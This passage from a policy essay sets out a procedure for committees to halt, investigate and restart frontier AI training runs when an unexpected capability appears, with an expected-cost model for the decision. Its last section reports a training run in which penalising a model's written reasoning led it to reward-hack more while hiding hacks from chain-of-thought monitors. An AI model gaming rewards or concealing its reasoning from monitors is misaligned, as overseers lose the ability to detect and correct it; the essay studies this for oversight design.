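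An AI developer that ignored its committee would face far weaker consequences. No American regulator has to approve a model before release, and the state laws don't require anyone to stop training. So a committee that only makes recommendations could still work, but someone with power would need to receive them at the same time as the chief executive. OpenAI already has part of this arrangement, since Transluce's full findings go to a board committee that can block a release. Anthropic could do the same by sending METR's unredacted findings to the Trust and letting METR disclose publicly whenever the company rejects a recommendation to hold.

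## A procedure from first signal to decision

When a model turns out to have an ability that nobody planned, the developer needs to know who acts first, what they check and who decides. The parts of such a procedure already exist, but no developer is known to have combined them. The charter comes from drug trials, and the FDA describes what one should contain. *Certified Safe*, the American licensing proposal, has detailed rules on forecasts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out a plan for stopping a run and restarting it. She wrote it for an imagined US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task, so a company would have to adapt it.

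| Step | Where it comes from | Use by AI developers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a charter | Drug trials | None known |
| Record a forecast with a range | *Certified Safe* | Forecasts are common, but no developer is known to stop a run for missing one |
| Test on a schedule | Drug trials | Common, though seldom at fixed intervals |
| Set an alert level below the danger level | Google's framework | In use for listed abilities |
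| Hold risky uses automatically | OpenAI | In use for misbehaviour, not for test scores |
| Let any employee stop the run | Hastings-Woodhouse, from factories | None known |
| Check that the signal is real | Ordinary good practice | Common |
| Test again, with new tasks and new testers | Drug trials | New tasks for Astra; no known rule requires new testers |
| Weigh benefit against harm | Drug trials | None known for a single ability during a run |
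| Decide in writing, with reasons | Drug trials; OpenAI's guidelines | Beginning at OpenAI |
| Set conditions for resuming | Hastings-Woodhouse; OpenAI | Uneven in 2026 |

A hypothetical case shows how the steps fit together. Halfway through a development run, an engineer asks the latest checkpoint to shorten an unsigned memo. The model shortens it and also correctly names the writer. Nobody had listed identifying anonymous authors as an expected capability, and no test covers it.

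### Before the run

It is best to agree on a charter before anyone knows whose plans it will disrupt. The FDA wants a charter to include the questions the committee must answer, the quorum and the conditions for calling an extra meeting. All members should accept it before the first interim look, and ideally before the trial starts. For a development run, the possible recommendations could be the six responses, which range from continuing the run to abandoning it.

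A charter can't name an ability that nobody has thought of, but the people who sign it can rehearse their decisions on hypothetical cases. When a committee will carry out planned changes to a clinical trial, the FDA advises it to discuss hypothetical scenarios with the sponsor at the design stage and check whether everyone considers the resulting actions reasonable. An AI developer could do this in an afternoon. If the executives would refuse to stop a run because the model can unmask anonymous writers, the committee should learn this before the run starts, while it can still ask for a different charter.

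*Certified Safe* would require forecasts with a tolerance range around each predicted score. The ranges for a very novel model could be wide at first, as long as the company refined them during training. The forecast would also determine how much security the company needs, so a company that forecasts too high would pay for protection it doesn't need, and one that forecasts too low would risk a forced pause.

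Those incentives disappear when the developer regulates itself. A training team can make its forecast ranges so wide that it never misses, and nobody penalizes it for doing so. Somebody outside the team should therefore approve the ranges.

The developer should also give a copy of its plans to someone outside the company, so that nobody can quietly revise the forecast later. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists information a company could share, including the expected dates of the run, the computing power and data it will use, the model's expected level of ability, and whether that will approach any risk threshold. The list also covers how staff will watch for surprises, who will test the model, and how many weeks the testers will have. Sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training,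 and Belfield was working out what that promise should mean in practice.

These items are useful partly because officials can check them against one another. If a company expects an ordinary model from a very large amount of computing power, an official has good reason to ask why. Belfield accepts that dates and computing power may be commercially sensitive, and that some details should go only to governments. But companies already have this information, so writing it down adds little to the cost of a run.

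### Scheduled tests and unscheduled reports

Staff can run small tests far more often than large ones. *Certified Safe* describes a hierarchy in which the smallest tests run very frequently, medium ones frequently and the full set at regular intervals.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and after every set increase in effective computing power. A frontier run typically lasts several months, so a quarterly report might arrive only once or twice, and the rule on computing power would have to trigger most reports. She cites company policies that called for tests after every twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind) increase. Over a 64-fold increase, those policies would produce six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

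Teams would also have to report whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting to be well below the threshold for stopping, so that leaders hear about a problem while they still have time to think. A score above the forecast range is a natural alert level, provided staff allow for the false alarms that come from running many tests. The memo would not set off this kind of alert, so the charter needs a second route, which could be any employee's written report that the model has done something the forecast doesn't cover.

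Such a report has to reach the right people quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to top officials, including the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department also holds drills in which staff try to deliver a message in under ten minutes. A company could, like CRITIC, send each report to all its recipients at once, even without a secure government network, so that a chief executive couldn't keep a surprise from the committee and the board.

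### A halt that anyone can start

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff, however junior, should be able to halt a training run immediately by telling a single point of contact, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go within several more hours to the project's board and a senior government official. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and the board would settle any remaining dispute. In a company, the independent committee could take the official's place.

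The idea of letting workers stop the work comes from factories. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and many construction and manufacturing firms let workers stop a job that looks unsafe. American law is narrower, since it lets workers refuse a task they reasonably fear will seriously injure them but doesn't entitle them to shut down the whole project.

An employee could abuse the power to halt a run, or panic and use it by mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a halt, but a request might take too long if the model was already doing damage. Mistaken halts do little harm if they are short. A hundred one-hour halts would delay a run by about four days, plus the time it takes to restart.

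The more likely problem is that nobody would use the power to halt a run, because employees own shares and know how unpopular a halt would be. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal way to dissent, like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel considers an employee's technical objection, ideally with no members from that employee's chain of command. At an AI project, a representative could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous.

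Some holds shouldn't depend on an employee's courage. When a score crosses the alert level, software could withdraw the checkpoint from its riskier uses, such as tasks with internet access or real customer data. This would extend OpenAI's 30-minute rule to test results. In the invented case there is no score, so the engineer's report would have to start the hold. The company would withdraw the checkpoint from general internal use and leave it available to testers on isolated machines. The engineer could also stop the training, but deciding whether it should stay stopped is harder, because one correct guess about one colleague is weak evidence.

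### Finding out whether the ability is real

Staff should look for an ordinary explanation first. The memo's file may contain its author's name, or the engineer may have mentioned the colleague earlier in the conversation. For a surprising test score, they would check for leaked answers, a faulty grader and reward hacking. These checks often take only a day or two.

If the signal persists, someone other than the engineer who noticed the ability should test it, because that engineer will tend to pick examples on which it works. Surprising results can disappear when retested, as the benefits of losartan and amlodipine did in new trials. A second team could collect one unpublished letter from each of 400 volunteers who have also published under their own names. Before testing, the team would write down how many correct answers would count as a serious ability.

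The team should also give the same letters to an earlier checkpoint, which is the closest thing it has to a control group. If the earlier checkpoint does just as well, the ability isn't new, and a model that customers already use may have it too.

OpenAI did part of this when it built a new test for Astra from recently published flaws. Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could go further and act as the second team.

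### Continue, investigate or halt

Testing takes time and may be the wrong choice if the signal is very faint or very alarming. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows when.

This example measures losses in weeks of delay to the run and uses p for the chance that the ability is dangerous. If the ability is dangerous and the developer continues, the harm equals 50 weeks of delay. A full halt lasts 8 weeks and prevents the harm. An investigation pauses the run for 2 weeks and never raises a false alarm. It catches 80% of real dangers, each of which then takes 6 more weeks to deal with. It misses the other 20%, which cause the harm.

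| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue | 50p |
| Investigate | 2 + p × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 50) = 2 + 14.8p |
| Halt | 8 |

Continuing and investigating have the same expected loss when 50p = 2 + 14.8p, or p is about 6%. Investigating and halting have the same expected loss when 2 + 14.8p = 8, or p is about 41%. So the developer should continue if the chance of danger is below 6%, investigate if it is between 6% and 41%, and halt if it is higher. At 10%, for example, the expected loss is 5 for continuing, about 3.5 for investigating and 8 for halting.

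The cutoffs depend heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Continue below | Halt above | Best choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 41% | Investigate |
| Harm costs 500 | 0.5% | 6% | **Halt** |
| A week's delay costs 2 | 13% | 61% | **Continue** |
| The investigation catches 50% of dangers | 9% | 21% | Investigate |
| The investigation catches 95% of dangers | 5% | 73% | Investigate |
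| One harmless ability in five raises a false alarm, costing 6 weeks | 9% | 35% | Investigate |

The first three rows describe the same model with the same test results and the same 10% chance of danger. The developer should investigate, halt or continue depending only on how much weight it gives to the harm and the delay.

Delay causes a greater loss when the capability is more valuable, because each week of waiting postpones its benefits. The cutoffs depend only on the ratio of the harm to the weekly loss from delay, so doubling the capability's value has the same effect as halving the harm. An executive who set the weekly loss at 6.25 or more would never have a reason to investigate or halt, since the loss over eight weeks would then be at least as large as the harm itself. Whoever sets the capability's value can therefore change the cutoffs without disputing any test results, so it shouldn't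 be someone whose shares rise with that value.

The charter can name who will estimate the value of an unexpected ability, even though it can't set that value in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and a separate team to manage the risks. A company could divide the work further by having different people estimate the chance of danger, the size of the harm and the loss from delay. Anyone who wanted a particular answer would then have to persuade several groups. The committee should also check whether the harm estimate has risen in proportion to the value estimate. If an ability proves twice as valuable and twice as dangerous as people first thought, the cutoffs stay the same.

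A developer should halt sooner if its tests are likely to miss real dangers. If an investigation catches only half of them, the developer should halt at a 21% chance of danger instead of 41%. Distrust of the tests is therefore not a reason to disregard a worrying result.

One investigation that finds nothing isn't always enough. If the chance of danger was 30% at the start, an investigation that catches 80% of dangers and finds nothing still leaves a chance of about 8%. That is above the 6% cutoff, so a second investigation would be worth its two weeks, provided it used different methods, since the same tests would probably miss the same things.

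### What the calculation leaves out

The expected-cost model assumes that enough saved time can offset any harm, but some harms are permanent. A dissident whom an AI system has exposed can't become anonymous again, and a company can't recall a stolen copy of a model. A developer can, however, lift a hold that turns out to be unnecessary. This difference is a reason to wait whenever waiting is likely to bring better evidence, even if continuing has the lower expected cost.

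In the model, a 1% chance of a harm of 5,000 is also no worse than a certain loss of 50. The model also adds together losses that fall on different people, even though the company bears much of the loss from delay and outsiders bear most of the harm. Hastings-Woodhouse partly addresses these problems through voting rules. Her board could take low-risk, reversible decisions by a simple majority but would need a supermajority for more consequential and perhaps irreversible ones. This rule is crude, but the board can apply it without putting a number on the harm.

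A halt prevents the harm only if nobody else causes it. If a rival would cause half of it anyway, the avoidable harm falls to 25 and the cutoffs rise to 13% and 61%, as they do when the loss from delay doubles. Anyone who wants to continue therefore has a reason to assume there is such a rival, so the committee should ask for evidence that one has the ability or soon will. A company that didn't foresee its own model's ability is in a poor position to predict when a competitor's model will have it. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, so two companies can be surprised by much the same thing.

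Restricted use is a fourth option. Suppose limiting the ability to vetted users loses 3 in value and prevents 90% of the harm. The expected loss is then 3 + 5p, which is lower than that of a full halt unless the danger is certain, and lower than that of investigating once p is above about 10%. If the restriction prevents only half the harm, the expected loss is 3 + 25p and restricted use is never the best option.

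The case for restricted use depends on how well the restriction works. A limit on users, for example, would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Developers won't know how well a restriction works until somebody tries to get around it, so they would often do best to restrict use and investigate at the same time.

### The decision and the restart

In the invented case, the second team reports that the latest checkpoint named the right author for 240 of the 400 letters, compared with 20 for the earlier checkpoint, so the ability is real and new. The committee might recommend continuing the run on isolated machines and letting only a few vetted researchers use the model on real documents.

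The committee should send its recommendation to the board and the chief executive together. The chief executive's decision should be in writing and include the estimated chance of danger, the values assigned to harm and delay, the names of the people who supplied each figure, and the strongest objection. OpenAI's September guidelines already require a dissenting report on each safety case, and the committee could ask for the same. Written estimates also help the committee check its judgment in later runs. If it has put the chance of danger at 20% for ten alarms, about two of them should have proved dangerous. If six did, the committee has been underestimating the danger.

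Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical team to present a safety case to the board before a halted run could resume, with an emergency plan for risks that appear once staff are using the model. She points to nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no accepted comparable figure, so she would let the board set one.

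Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. That follows from her standard, but few companies would accept a rule that might pause their work until the science improves. A developer could instead require a safety case for only the next stage. Her own plan has separate checkpoints before pretraining, after it, before internal use, and whenever a model is about to get new permissions. A team could then argue that two more weeks of training on isolated machines would be safe, without having to show that the model would be safe to release.

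*Certified Safe* proposes that when a model misses its forecast, the company should revise its predictions for the rest of the run. The regulator could then pause training if it would probably have refused to authorise a run with those predictions. The paper's extreme example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly. A company's committee could likewise ask whether it would have approved the run if it had known about the ability at the start. If so, it could let training continue to the next checkpoint and check the revised forecast there.

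A condition for resuming works best when it is a number and the decision has an expiry date. In the invented case, the company might open the model to all staff once a team of testers, given two weeks and every available tool, could identify no more than 20 of 400 new authors. The committee would review the restriction after eight weeks in any case, so that nobody could forget about it.

### Repairing the cause instead of hiding the signal

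A training team can easily meet that condition by penalising the model whenever it names an author. The score will fall, but the model may have learned only to withhold the name. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to fix the underlying problem, not just the model's scores on the available tests. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a hasty patch can reinforce the bad behaviour it was supposed to remove.

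*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning in one of its training runs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, so anyone who watched only the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem was going away.

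But the solutions themselves got worse, with features associated with reward hacking becoming 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The penalty would then have roughly quadrupled the number of hacks that a monitor reading the reasoning could easily miss.

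Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. In that run the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so reading a model's reasoning remains worthwhile, which is a good reason not to train against it. Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

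Some models may be able to hide their reasoning without such training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A developer needs to test for this ability before relying on reading a model's reasoning.

Google could tell that the hacking had continued because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. A developer should also judge a repair by a measure that the repair could not have influenced. For the model that identifies authors, the second team would add new letters to the test and keep them from the people doing the training. It would also try to restore the ability with a little extra training. If a few hours of training restored the score, the repair had only hidden the ability, and the restriction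 on its use should stay.
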